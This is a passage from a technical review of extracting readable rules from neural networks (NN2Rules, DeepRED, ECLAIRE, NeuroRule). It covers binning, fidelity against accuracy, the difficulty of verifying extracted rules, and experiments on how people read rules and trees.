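For n₁, red alone reaches 3, so LINRULE records the rule "red". Yellow contributes 0 and size can add at most 1, so no rule starts with yellow. The same search with all signs reversed finds the combinations that switch the neuron off. A sum of exactly zero can count as on or off, because ReLU returns zero either way. LINRULE stores each rule with the neuron's formula, which is the weighted sum if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off.

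For the later layers, NEURONRULE takes one rule from each neuron in the previous layer and joins them with "and". If the rules don't contradict one another, it multiplies their formulas by the current neuron's weights and adds them up. The result is a weighted sum of the original inputs, so LINRULE can search it for further conditions. In the tomato network, "red" from n₁ and "red" from n₂ combine into "red", with the formula 2·medium + 2·big − 1. LINRULE then adds "medium" or "big".

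This is the same multiplication of weights that turns a ReLU network into an oblique tree, but each region is now described in terms of single features.

### Why the features have a fixed order

If a layer has six neurons with 1,000 rules each, there are 10¹⁸ ways to combine one rule from every neuron. Lal and Mithal avoid trying them all by listing the features in every rule in the same order, without skipping any. Two rules are then compatible only if the shorter one is the beginning of the longer one. "Red" and "red, small" combine into "red, small", while "yellow" and "red, small" contradict each other. After sorting each neuron's list of rules alphabetically, the program can merge two lists in a single pass. The six lists produce at most 6,000 combined rules.

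The disadvantage is that a rule can't start with a later feature. Suppose a network for the Cars dataset, which has six features, used only the last one. A single condition could describe when it predicts yes. But in the fixed order, each rule must first specify a value for the other five features, which takes 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 432 rules of six conditions each. Lal and Mithal call this fragmentation and leave a better choice of order to future work. Like the income condition in the loan tree, the extra conditions are unnecessary. Dropping one feature at a time would remove them, but the shortened rules could then overlap.

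Another remedy is to let different branches share the nodes that follow. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) do this in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* for networks with yes-or-no inputs and neurons that output only 0 or 1. They turn each neuron into a decision diagram, a tree whose branches can rejoin. If the weights are whole numbers, branches with the same running total of weights can rejoin at one node, because only the total affects the rest of the calculation. The diagram's size is then at most proportional to the number of features times the sum of the absolute weights and threshold. This let them convert networks with hundreds of features, up from dozens with their earlier method. Weights that aren't whole numbers must first be shortened to fewer decimal places, which could change a prediction.

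Finding exact rules can take a lot of computation even when the number of possible inputs is finite. Thirty yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* proves that even checking whether given rules hold for a network is co-NP-complete when all inputs are 0 or 1, so there is probably no method that is fast for every network.

### How many rules the networks needed

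Lal and Mithal tested NN2Rules on four public datasets, using networks with hidden layers of six and three neurons. They extracted only the rules for the positive class, since every other input belongs to the negative class:

| Dataset | Features | Possible inputs | Distinct positive training examples | All positive rules | Rules with training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 9 | 108,864 | 1,793 | 12,802 | 553 |
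| Contraception | 9 | 18,432 | 344 | 2,064 | 134 |
| Nursery | 8 | 12,960 | 6,663 | 280 | 242 |
| Cars | 6 | 1,728 | 414 | 182 | 163 |

On the Adult dataset, the complete list has seven times as many rules as there are distinct positive training examples, and 96% of the rules cover none of the training data. Most of the list therefore describes how the model behaves on inputs outside that data, as with the trees that reproduce a forest.

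Lal and Mithal give no rule lengths, but we can estimate them for Adult if the rules test features in the order the paper lists them. A rule with seven conditions or fewer doesn't test the last two features, so it covers at least 8 × 2 = 16 inputs, one for each combination of their values. The average rule covers at most 8.5 inputs, so roughly half the rules or more must have eight or nine conditions.

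The NN2Rules paper gives no run times either. All four input spaces are small enough for a computer to run the network on every combination of inputs, so the experiments don't show how NN2Rules performs on input spaces too large for that. For comparison, Benamira and colleagues report that extracting rules from TT-rules, whose blocks have at most nine inputs, took 7 to 17 seconds on the Adult dataset.

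The complete lists agreed with the networks on every test example, as they must. Lal and Mithal also tested a shorter list, which keeps only the rules that cover training examples, and two kinds of decision tree. One tree learned from the data and the other from the network's predictions. The table shows fidelity on all test examples, with fidelity on the network's mistakes in brackets:

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Tree trained on the data | Tree trained on the network | Shorter rule list |
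|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.4% | 94.1% (83.4%) | 94.9% (85.5%) | 99.2% (98.2%) |
| Contraception | 64.7% | 82.0% (79.8%) | 93.6% (90.4%) | 95.9% (93.3%) |
| Nursery | 98.8% | 98.4% (87.5%) | 98.4% (87.5%) | 98.5% (53.1%) |
| Cars | 96.2% | 93.1% (46.2%) | 95.1% (38.5%) | 94.5% (53.8%) |

On Adult, 553 rules reproduce almost all of the network's predictions. On Cars, if 19 of the 182 rules are dropped, the rest fail to reproduce almost half of the network's mistakes, which are the predictions that someone debugging the network most needs to explain. The Cars percentages match 6, 5 and 7 out of 13, so they are probably based on only 13 mistakes.

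The comparison puts the second tree at an unnecessary disadvantage. Lal and Mithal call it TREPAN, but their simplified version learns only from the training examples, whereas the original also queries the network on new inputs. They don't report the size of either tree, so we can't tell how much longer the rule lists are than the trees, which have lower fidelity.

### Bins and their edges

NN2Rules accepts only categories, so numerical features must first be binned. Lal and Mithal used three bins for each numerical feature in Adult. The rules exactly match the network trained on these bins, and the bin edges become the thresholds. If the middle bin for age runs from 30 to 50, every condition on age compares it with 30 or 50. The network receives the same age input for a 31-year-old and a 49-year-old, so any approximation comes from binning the data before training, not from extracting the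 rules.

Some edges are unnecessary. Suppose the tomato sizes are bins of diameter, with small up to 5 cm, medium above 5 and up to 7 cm, and big above 7 cm. Medium and big both have weight 2 in n₁ and weight 3 in n₂, so the network treats them the same. We can delete the edge at 7 cm and merge the two rules into "if red and diameter above 5 cm, ripe" without changing the probability for any tomato. The interval check wouldn't detect that this edge is unnecessary, just as it misses neighbouring regions of a one-input network that share a formula.

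Trained weights are rarely identical, so it is often more useful to require only that the bins on either side of an edge give the same predicted class. If the weight of "big" in n₁ were 3 instead of 2, big red tomatoes would have an 88% probability of being ripe and medium red ones 73%. Deleting the edge would still preserve every predicted class, but not the probabilities. Whether we want to preserve classes or probabilities, the two bins must agree for every combination of the other features. If they agreed only for red tomatoes, we could leave the edge out of the rule for red tomatoes but would still need it for yellow ones. To check an age edge in Adult, a program would have to compare 36,288 pairs of inputs, which is easy.

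Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, found a removable edge in a trained model. Their network, MEDIC, learns three bins per feature along with its other weights. On liver disease data, it placed the lower edge for copper at −8.98. A copper level can't be negative, so no patient falls into the first bin, and we can delete the edge and keep the other two bins.

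### What binning gains and loses

Bins make exact rules possible, and they can also match the categories that people already use. MEDIC's lower bin edge for albumin, a blood protein, was 3.7 g/dL, close to the clinical limit of 3.5. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) bins every numerical input to its insurance-pricing networks, partly because actuaries commonly group values into bands.

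Binning loses any variation within a bin. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) points out that, for a model that adds up many small trees, more data can't recover this variation, though narrower bins reduce the error.

Binning doesn't always make a network less accurate, however. Gorishniy, Rubachev and Babenko (2022), in *On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning*, trained networks on the original numbers and on two kinds of bins. One kind puts the same number of training examples in each bin. The other takes its bin edges from the thresholds of a small decision tree trained on each feature alone.

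| Dataset | Original numbers | Equally filled bins | Bins from a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (accuracy) | 0.854 | 0.860 | 0.869 |
| CH, 10,000 records in two classes (accuracy) | 0.856 | 0.815 | 0.855 |
| California Housing (error, lower is better) | 0.495 | 0.462 | 0.464 |

Bins improved the results on Adult and California Housing. On CH, equally filled bins lowered the score by four percentage points, but bins from a tree lowered it by almost nothing, so the position of the edges can greatly affect the results. Gorishniy and colleagues tuned the bins for each dataset, so these results don't show that three bins are enough.

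The best number of bins also depends on the amount of training data. Liu, Liu and Zhang (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Feature Discretization*, trained networks on HIGGS, a physics dataset. With all the data, the score rose from 79.4 with five bins to 82.6 with 100. With 1% of the data, it was 77.9 with five bins, 79.5 with ten and 76.9 with 100, presumably because many of the 100 bins held too few examples.

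Finer bins also increase the number of possible inputs that exact rules must cover. Lal and Mithal's version of Adult has four numerical features, and using 20 bins for each instead of three would raise the number of possible inputs from 108,864 to about 215 million. The number of rules need not grow as fast, since one rule can cover many inputs, but there are already more than 12,000 rules with three bins.

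Fixed edges also can't change with the values of other features. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) notes that most binning methods choose the edges for each feature separately. If the income a borrower needs depends on age, the same income edges must still be used for all ages. LEURN can move its income threshold based on the result of its age test, whereas a network trained on bins is limited to the fixed edges.

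## ECLAIRE and NeuroRule: short rule sets that approximate a network

NN2Rules needed more than 12,000 rules to match a small network exactly on the Adult dataset. ECLAIRE and NeuroRule produce shorter rule sets that don't always agree with the network. ECLAIRE, from 2021, builds its rules from the network's activations, which are the outputs of its hidden neurons. NeuroRule, from 2026, evolves rules to match the network's answers without using its internals. Both papers use the number of rules or conditions as a proxy for readability.

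### DeepRED, the forerunner of ECLAIRE

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), in *DeepRED*, extended an older method from networks with one hidden layer to networks with any number. Their algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record all the activations.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the network's class from the activations in the last hidden layer. Its rules contain conditions such as "h₁ above 0.5", where h₁ is one neuron's activation.
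3. For each of these conditions, train another tree to predict from the previous layer whether the condition is true.
4. Repeat step 3 until all the conditions are about input features.
5. Substitute the rules into one another, layer by layer, and delete contradictory rules and redundant conditions.

Suppose a loan network has one hidden layer, and step 2 gives the rule "if h₁ is above 0.5 and h₂ is at most 0.6, approve". According to the trees from step 3, the first condition is true if income is above 50, or if income is at most 50 and savings are above 20. The second is true if age is above 30, or if age is at most 30 and income is above 60. Step 5 combines each way of meeting the first condition with each way of meeting the second:

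| Way to meet the first condition | Way to meet the second condition | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| income above 50 | age above 30 | income above 50, age above 30 |
| income above 50 | age at most 30, income above 60 | income above 60, age at most 30 |
| income at most 50, savings above 20 | age above 30 | income at most 50, savings above 20, age above 30 |
| income at most 50, savings above 20 | age at most 30, income above 60 | none, because the income conditions contradict each other |

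The clean-up changes no predictions, but the trees built before it are approximations. Each tree is fitted to examples, so its predictions for a neuron may be wrong on other inputs, and these errors can build up from layer to layer.

The number of rules also multiplies. In this example, two conditions with two ways to meet each gave four combinations. Five conditions with ten ways to meet each would give 100,000. Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five networks with various settings, and 65 of the 141 runs failed. Most of the failed runs needed more than 10 GB of memory, and the rest took longer than 24 hours.

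DeepRED did best on a network that computes parity (XOR), which is whether an odd number of its eight binary inputs are 1. From 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules that matched the network on all 256, whereas a decision tree trained only on the network's outputs did no better than guessing on inputs outside its training set. DeepRED doesn't need examples of every combination of the eight inputs because the hidden layers break the problem into smaller ones. With four inputs, four well-chosen examples out of 16 can be enough.

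The rules for this network had 1,024 conditions in total, and no rule set of this form could have fewer. Changing any one of the eight inputs changes the answer, so each of the 128 positive input combinations needs its own rule with all eight conditions.

### How ECLAIRE keeps the list from multiplying

ECLAIRE stands for Efficient Clause-wise Rule Extraction. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the multiplication by replacing a whole rule at once instead of one condition at a time:

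1. For one hidden layer, train a tree to predict the network's class from that layer's activations, and write the tree as rules.
2. For each rule, mark which training examples meet all of its conditions.
3. Train a second tree to predict these marks directly from the input features.
4. Take the second tree's rules for "meets all conditions" and give them the class of the original rule.
5. Do the same for every other hidden layer, and put all the resulting rules in one list.

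In the loan example, DeepRED trains one tree for "h₁ above 0.5" and another for "h₂ at most 0.6". ECLAIRE trains a single tree for "h₁ above 0.5 and h₂ at most 0.6". If that tree has three rules for "yes", ECLAIRE adds three rules to the list. ECLAIRE also rewrites conditions on each hidden layer directly in terms of the inputs, so every final rule depends on only two approximations, however deep the network is.

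Rules from different layers can overlap and disagree, so they vote. An input that meets none of the rules gets a default class.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prove that, with the tree learner C5.0, the running time grows at most in proportion to

d × N³ × m

where d is the number of hidden layers, N is the number of training examples and m is the largest number of values in any layer. Doubling the number of examples can therefore make ECLAIRE take up to eight times as long. DeepRED's running time can grow exponentially with the depth of the network.

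### ECLAIRE's results

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested ECLAIRE on six tasks. One was an artificial XOR problem, two used gene activity to classify breast tumours, two came from particle physics (MAGIC and MiniBooNE), and one was to recognise letters. They compared it with a version of DeepRED that uses C5.0, and with a C5.0 tree trained only on the network's predictions. The table shows fidelity on test data, with the number of rules in brackets:

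| Task | DeepRED | ECLAIRE | Tree trained on the network's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 88.1% (9,150) | 91.4% (87) | 53.0% (1) |
| Tumour receptor type | 92.3% (4,141) | 94.7% (48) | 93.0% (22) |
| Tumour tissue type | 89.3% (599) | 89.4% (30) | 89.3% (13) |
| MAGIC | 81.0% (5,143) | 87.4% (396) | 85.4% (58) |
| MiniBooNE | 86.4% (263) | 94.6% (1,485) | 94.1% (151) |
| Letters | 4.1% (16,203) | 55.7% (1,219) | 60.3% (468) |

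The next table shows accuracy and running time:

| Task | Network's accuracy | ECLAIRE's accuracy | DeepRED's time | ECLAIRE's time | Tree's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 96.6% | 91.8% | 391 s | 4 s | 0.2 s |
| Tumour receptor type | 97.9% | 94.1% | 329 s | 61 s | 21 s |
| Tumour tissue type | 91.2% | 88.9% | 523 s | 54 s | 17 s |
| MAGIC | 86.3% | 84.6% | 708 s | 58 s | 3 s |
| MiniBooNE | unclear | 91.4% | 3,983 s | 2,931 s | 87 s |
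| Letters | 95.0% | 55.7% | 2,849 s | 473 s | 5 s |

(The paper gives the MiniBooNE network an accuracy of 97.9%, which can't be right. ECLAIRE's rules disagree with that network on 5.4% of inputs, so their accuracy would have to be at least 92.5%.)

ECLAIRE was faster than DeepRED on every task and its fidelity was at least as high, usually with far fewer rules. MiniBooNE was the exception on rule count, because DeepRED finished in time only with settings that pruned its trees heavily.

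ECLAIRE compares less favourably with the simple tree. On MAGIC, ECLAIRE gains two percentage points of fidelity but needs seven times as many rules. On MiniBooNE, it gains half a point with ten times as many. On letters, the simple tree is both shorter and more faithful. The low fidelity on letters is partly due to C5.0. With CART as the tree learner, ECLAIRE reached 85.3% fidelity with 3,706 rules, but a CART tree trained on the network's predictions reached 85.2% with 1,094.

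Using the hidden layers helps a lot only on the XOR task. Each example has ten features between 0 and 1, and the answer is yes if exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. The simple tree found no useful rule, but two rules with two conditions each, plus a default, describe the task perfectly. Since the network gives the correct answer 96.6% of the time, those two rules would have a fidelity of 96.6%. ECLAIRE's set of 87 rules is therefore both longer and less faithful than it could be.

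High fidelity can also be uninformative when one class is much more common than the other. In the tissue task, 91.3% of the tumours belong to one class, so always predicting that class would be right more often than ECLAIRE's 30 rules. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore prefer AUC for this task. ECLAIRE's AUC was 77.4% and DeepRED's was 73.6%, while a constant prediction would score 50%.

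All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used results on the test data to choose each method's value for a C5.0 setting, the smallest number of examples it may split. They name ECLAIRE's sensitivity to this setting as its main weakness. ECLAIRE does need less data than they gave it. On MiniBooNE, using half of the training examples roughly halved both the running time and the number of rules, and lowered fidelity by less than half a point.

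### Are hidden layers a good source of rules?

DeepRED and ECLAIRE both assume that short rules can describe what happens in a hidden layer. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) casts doubt on this. It searches each layer for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions are true" that best balance simplicity and accuracy. It often found no rules for the inner layers that were both simple and accurate enough.

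Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, avoid the growth differently. They train trees layer by layer, much as DeepRED does, but leave out the final substitution, so the result is a chain of short rules in a logic programming language. One rule for a small XOR network predicts 0 when a certain hidden neuron is at or below −0.372, and further rules describe when that happens. The chain shows which neurons matter, but readers have to follow conditions on hidden neurons that have no obvious meaning outside the network.

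*Bern2Edge* first trains a smaller network to imitate the original, using activation functions with learned curves. It then takes its rules from the rising and falling parts of those curves. This adds another approximation, since the rules describe the smaller network. The method is meant for running models on cheap hardware, where using the rules lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

### How NeuroRule evolves rules

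Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, don't train any trees. Their program keeps a population of 100 rule sets and improves it over 200 generations. In each generation, it combines rules from pairs of rule sets and makes random changes, called mutations, such as moving a threshold or removing a condition. Two scores determine which rule sets survive:

- agreement = the share of inputs on which the rule set gives the same class as the network
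- conciseness = −1 × the total number of conditions in the rule set

The first score, which the paper calls accuracy, is fidelity measured on the data used for the evolution. The program keeps the two scores separate and favours a rule set if no other is better on one score and at least as good on the other. For example, a rule set with 95% fidelity and ten conditions can survive alongside one with 93% and three conditions. One with 92% and five conditions is worse than the second on both scores, so it is likely to be dropped.

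NeuroRule discards any mutation that produces a contradiction or a redundant condition, whereas DeepRED removes redundant conditions after merging its rules.

As in ECLAIRE, several rules can apply to one input. Each rule has a coefficient, and the rule set predicts the class with the highest total. If no rule applies, a default rule gives the answer.

Some of NeuroRule's conditions are not univariate, because a condition can multiply a feature by a number or raise it to a power, and can compare the result with another feature instead of a fixed threshold. An example of such an oblique rule is "twice savings above income". Oblique rules can need far fewer conditions than univariate ones. Approximating the border "y above x" to within 1% took 50 boxes with univariate rules, but NeuroRule can state it exactly in one condition. Its condition counts are therefore not directly comparable with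 ECLAIRE's. Kodavanti and colleagues don't report how many of their final conditions compare two features.

### Fewer conditions on three medical datasets

Kodavanti and colleagues tested NeuroRule on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes datasets, using networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons. They trained on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of each dataset and tested extrapolation on the remaining examples, which had extreme values. For each split, they report averages over ten runs.

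The table shows the average number of conditions when only agreement counted, followed by the number when conciseness counted too:

| Dataset | Middle 80% | Middle 90% | Middle 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 38.6 → 1.5 | 73.3 → 1.9 | 64.4 → 2.5 |
| Heart disease | 132.4 → 7.0 | 75.0 → 6.5 | 117.0 → 5.1 |
| Diabetes | 102.9 → 5.8 | 101.2 → 13.9 | 196.8 → 10.1 |

Some of these averages can't come from ten runs. The paper gives the first as 38.625, which can be the average of eight whole numbers but not of ten. Some runs may be missing, but the reduction is far too large for missing runs to explain.

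An average of 1.5 conditions means that many of the breast cancer rule sets have just one or two conditions and a default. These are the accuracies for the 80% split, measured against the real diagnoses:

| Dataset | Test data | Network | Long rule sets | Short rule sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | within the training range | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Breast cancer | outside it | 0.759 | 0.909 | 0.925 |
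| Heart disease | within the training range | 0.888 | 0.900 | 0.893 |
| Heart disease | outside it | 0.777 | 0.829 | 0.848 |
| Diabetes | within the training range | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.724 |
| Diabetes | outside it | 0.692 | 0.700 | 0.698 |

Shortening the rules barely changed accuracy. Averaged over the three datasets and three splits, the long rule sets scored 0.844 within the training range and the short ones 0.847. Outside that range, the long ones scored 0.825 and the short ones 0.826. The scores within the range may be slightly too high, because the researchers picked one rule set from each run by its accuracy there, apparently on the same test data.

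### Does this end the trade-off?

Kodavanti and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the usual trade-off between performance and explainability. They also say that a few rules can capture the network's behaviour "without significant information loss". Their accuracy results largely support the first conclusion for these datasets, although the network was more accurate than the short rules within the training range in eight of nine comparisons.

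The second conclusion is about fidelity, but the paper reports no fidelity on test data. We can work it out in one case, breast cancer, where the network trained on the middle 80% made no mistakes within that range. Any mistake by the rules there is also a disagreement with the network, so their fidelity equals their accuracy, 94.7%, and about one prediction in 19 differs from the network's.

Outside the range, we can calculate limits on fidelity. The long rule sets were right on 90.9% of inputs and the network on 75.9%, so on average the two must have disagreed on at least 15% of inputs. They disagreed on at most 33.2%, which would happen if they never made a mistake on the same input. Fidelity was therefore between 66.8% and 85%. For the short rule sets, the same calculation gives 68.4% to 83.4%. The rules predict better because they depart from the network, so they are a poor guide to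 what the network does with unusual patients.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. When the network misclassifies an input, the rules can classify it correctly only by disagreeing with the network, which lowers their fidelity.

Zhou argues that researchers had confused two goals. The first is to get an accurate model that people can understand, using the network only as a tool, and Zhou would drop fidelity from the evaluation in this case. The second is to understand how a particular network works, which makes fidelity essential and accuracy irrelevant. Rules that are more accurate than the network are even undesirable for this second goal, because they don't show how the network works.

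NeuroRule mixes the two goals. It selects rules by their agreement with the network, evaluates the result by accuracy, and presents the rules as an explanation of the network. Rules that correct the network's errors would mislead a hospital that already uses the network and wants to know where it fails.

A good reply to this objection is that the hospital could replace the network with the short rules if they are about as accurate on ordinary patients and more accurate on unusual ones. Fidelity to the network would then no longer matter. The breast cancer results outside the 80% range favour this choice, but those for the 95% split don't, because the network scored 0.987 on the extreme cases and the short rules scored 0.930.

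However, a hospital that only wants good rules may not need the network. Kodavanti and colleagues also ran EVOTER, the earlier method on which NeuroRule is based, which evolves rules directly from the real diagnoses. When conciseness counted, both methods averaged 0.847 within the training range over the nine splits. Outside it, EVOTER averaged 0.828 and NeuroRule 0.826. NeuroRule's short rule sets had fewer conditions in only six of the nine comparisons, although the paper says it consistently needs fewer. The network did help when only agreement counted. NeuroRule's average was then higher by about half a point within the range and 1.5 points outside it.

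NeuroRule can still be useful when someone has the network but not the original data. To test this, the researchers generated random inputs within each feature's range and used the network's outputs as the target. The resulting rules were less accurate. In the 95% split for breast cancer, for example, accuracy within the training range fell from 0.899 to 0.824. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network behaves badly where it had little training data, and that rules evolved on random inputs copy more of this behaviour. They call this noise that distorts the rules, but rules meant to help someone understand the network should describe that behaviour too.

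Reporting fidelity separately would show such differences. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) does this for a type of network that classifies linked items. On one dataset, its method reached a fidelity of 99.9% with 31 rules, while an earlier method reached 69.7% with 153. A better method can therefore produce a list that is both shorter and more faithful. But better methods can't remove the conflict Zhou describes between fidelity and accuracy as long as the network makes mistakes.

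### Proving that a rule holds for a network

Even when measured fidelity is 99.9%, a particular rule may not always be true of the network. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* examines how hard it is to find out. It defines a rule as a statement that whenever the input meets certain conditions, the network's output meets certain others. Checking a set of univariate rules is co-NP-complete both for networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and for ReLU networks, and the same is true of oblique rules. Someone who has a counterexample can therefore quickly show that a rule is false, but probably no method can quickly confirm every true rule.

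To show that a rule is false, we need an input that meets its conditions but gets a different output from the one the rule predicts. The proof describes this input by its activation pattern and which side of each threshold it lies on. Once these are fixed, the network is a weighted sum, so a solver only has to check whether some linear inequalities have a solution. To prove that a rule is true, we have to show that no pattern contains such an input, and the number of patterns can double with each added neuron.

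The proof that this is hard uses 3-SAT, the clause problem from the proof about born-again trees. For any list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", one can build a ReLU network with one input per letter. Its output reaches 1 if some choice of true and false makes all the clauses true, and stays at 0 for inputs between 0 and 1 if no choice does. The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" then holds exactly when the clauses can't all be true, so a fast way to check such rules would also solve 3-SAT quickly. This rule is already very simple and the difficulty comes from the network, so making rules shorter doesn't guarantee that they are easy to check.

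This result is about the worst case. The networks in the NeuroRule experiments have only 48 hidden neurons, so checking a rule with one or two conditions might be feasible, but Kodavanti and colleagues don't report doing so. A check would also have to cover the whole rule set, because the rules in NeuroRule and ECLAIRE vote, and the vote can give the same class as the network even on inputs where one rule is wrong about the network.

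Some methods check the rules as they extract them. Zilke and colleagues mention VIA, a 1990s method that treats the network as a black box but searches for provably correct rules.

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* also examines whether a set of rules is consistent, meaning that at least one network could obey all of them, and whether it is exhaustive, meaning that it allows at most one output for every input. Neither question requires a particular network, but both are co-NP-hard for univariate rules, so they are probably no easier in the worst case than checking the rules against a network.

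A final theorem shows that if a finite set of rules of this kind completely determines the numerical output of a ReLU network, that output must be constant. Suppose a network returns 2x, and a rule puts the output between 0 and 2 whenever x is between 0 and 1. Another network could give the same outputs at 0 and 1 but return 1.5 instead of 1 at x = 0.5, and it would still satisfy the rule. Dividing the interval into 100 narrower ones, each with its own rule, makes the possible changes smaller but doesn't eliminate them. The theorem doesn't apply to the tree for the x² network, because its leaves give the output as a formula in x instead of a range.

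## Experiments on how people read rules

Most papers on rule extraction measure readability by counting rules or conditions, as Kodavanti and colleagues did for NeuroRule. Experiments with people measure whether they can follow a rule correctly, whether they can use it to predict what a model will do, and how convincing they find it. A rule can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, "Approve everyone" is easy to follow, but it predicts a selective lender's decisions badly, and few people would find it a convincing explanation.

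### Following a rule correctly

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people online and kept 367, excluding most of the others for failing the practice questions. Participants read rules about which meals or medicines suit imaginary aliens, so prior knowledge couldn't help them. They had to choose a suitable item, check a recommendation, or decide whether a change in the alien's situation would change the answer.

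The researchers made the rules more complex in several ways and measured how much longer people took to answer correctly:

| What they increased | Range | Extra time per step, medicines | Extra time per step, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly defined concepts | 1 to 5 | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| Items in each rule's answer | 2 or 5 | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Rules in the set | 2 to 10 | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| Times each condition appears | 2 to 5 | 1.9 s (not significant) | 0.9 s (not significant) |

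A new concept is a name for a combination of conditions that several rules use. For example, "settled" could mean "employed and over 30", so that a rule reads "if settled and income above 40, approve". Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two rules to ten added only eight or nine. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when they read the full combination each time than when they looked up a name. Names can reduce the number of conditions, so counting conditions may favour the version that people read more slowly. Trieu and Son's extracted rules have this structure, since they refer to hidden neurons that other rules define.

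None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think any difficulty showed up in the response times, because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed. The evidence on repeated conditions is mixed. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 study of 100 people in which repetition made readers slower and less satisfied.

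For decision trees, the most important factor seems to be how far down people have to read. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) tested 69 students and researchers, most of them in computing, on trees with 3 to 11 leaves that classify animals. When participants classified an animal, a deeper leaf significantly increased response time in 13 of 18 comparisons and perceived difficulty in 16. Accuracy stayed at about 98% regardless of depth. In a harder task, where participants had to find an unusual property of a class, data-mining experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%.

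These results partly support counting leaves as a measure of difficulty. When participants rated whole trees, the average difficulty rating correlated with the number of leaves at 0.97. But presentation mattered at least as much as size. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants preferred a tree with four leaves to one with ten by 1.92 points, and a diagram to a plain-text version of the same tree by 2.31 points.

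In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables with trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. The students classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and voted them the easiest to use.

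### Predicting what the model will do

People who follow a rule correctly will still mispredict the model wherever the rule and the model disagree. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict the output of a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms from six features. Some participants learned from a decision tree of depth two or three, some from a list of weights to multiply by the features and add up, and some from both in alternation. Each person made 40 predictions, some with the explanation in view and some from memory. The researchers had already excluded another 300 people who failed questions about how to read the explanations.

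When participants could see the tree, they correctly predicted the network's output for 78.7% of mushrooms and 74.8% of wines. From memory, they were right 63.9% of the time for both, compared with 50% for guessing. Hiding the weights made no significant difference to accuracy, so people seem to remember weights more easily than thresholds. Neither format was better overall. The tree worked better for mushrooms when participants could see the explanation (78.7% against 65.6%), but weights worked better for wines when they couldn't (72.3% against 63.9%).

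The researchers chose examples on which each explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, so we can estimate how often people misread the tree. If they follow it correctly in a share p of cases, and their slips have nothing to do with the tree's own errors, then

accuracy = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

The second term covers mistakes in applying the tree that happen to give the network's answer. An accuracy of 78.7% gives a p of about 86%, and 74.8% gives 81%. People apparently misapplied the tree in about one case in six, even though it was small and in front of them.

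Making the explanations more complex (for trees, a depth of three instead of two) had no significant effect on accuracy. If readability were measured by counting conditions, the shallower trees would score clearly better.

Experiments like this are hard to run on a large scale, so some researchers now use language models in place of human readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make predictions without using the explanation. If they do, a correct prediction isn't evidence that the explanation would help a person.

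### Finding a rule convincing

In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) tested the common assumption that people prefer shorter rules. They showed online workers pairs of rules that differed in length but covered a similar number of cases, and asked which rule was more plausible. In one pair, both rules classified a mushroom as edible. The shorter rule's only condition was that the mushroom smells of anise, while the longer rule's conditions were a broad gill, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

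The first experiment collected 1,002 judgments from 258 people. The researchers then repeated it with new participants, who first had to pass a quiz showing that they understood "and". The table gives the correlation between length and preference, where a positive number means that people preferred longer rules:

| Subject | Rule pairs | Correlation | Correlation after the quiz on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
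| Mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 0.05 (not significant) | not reported |
| Films | 32 | −0.01 (not significant) | not reported |

People didn't prefer shorter rules on any subject, and on two they preferred longer ones. This may be partly because they misunderstood "and". In everyday language, "friends and colleagues" usually includes people who are only one or the other, so some readers may think that an extra condition makes a rule cover more cases. When the entry quiz included questions about this, the share of people who failed it rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. The preference for longer rules then disappeared for cities but not for mushrooms. With only ten pairs, a few unusual rules could have strongly influenced the mushroom result.

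Prior knowledge may also matter. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study in which students found larger models easier to understand when they knew the subject, but smaller ones easier when they didn't. In another study, from 1993, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that gave a weight for every feature.

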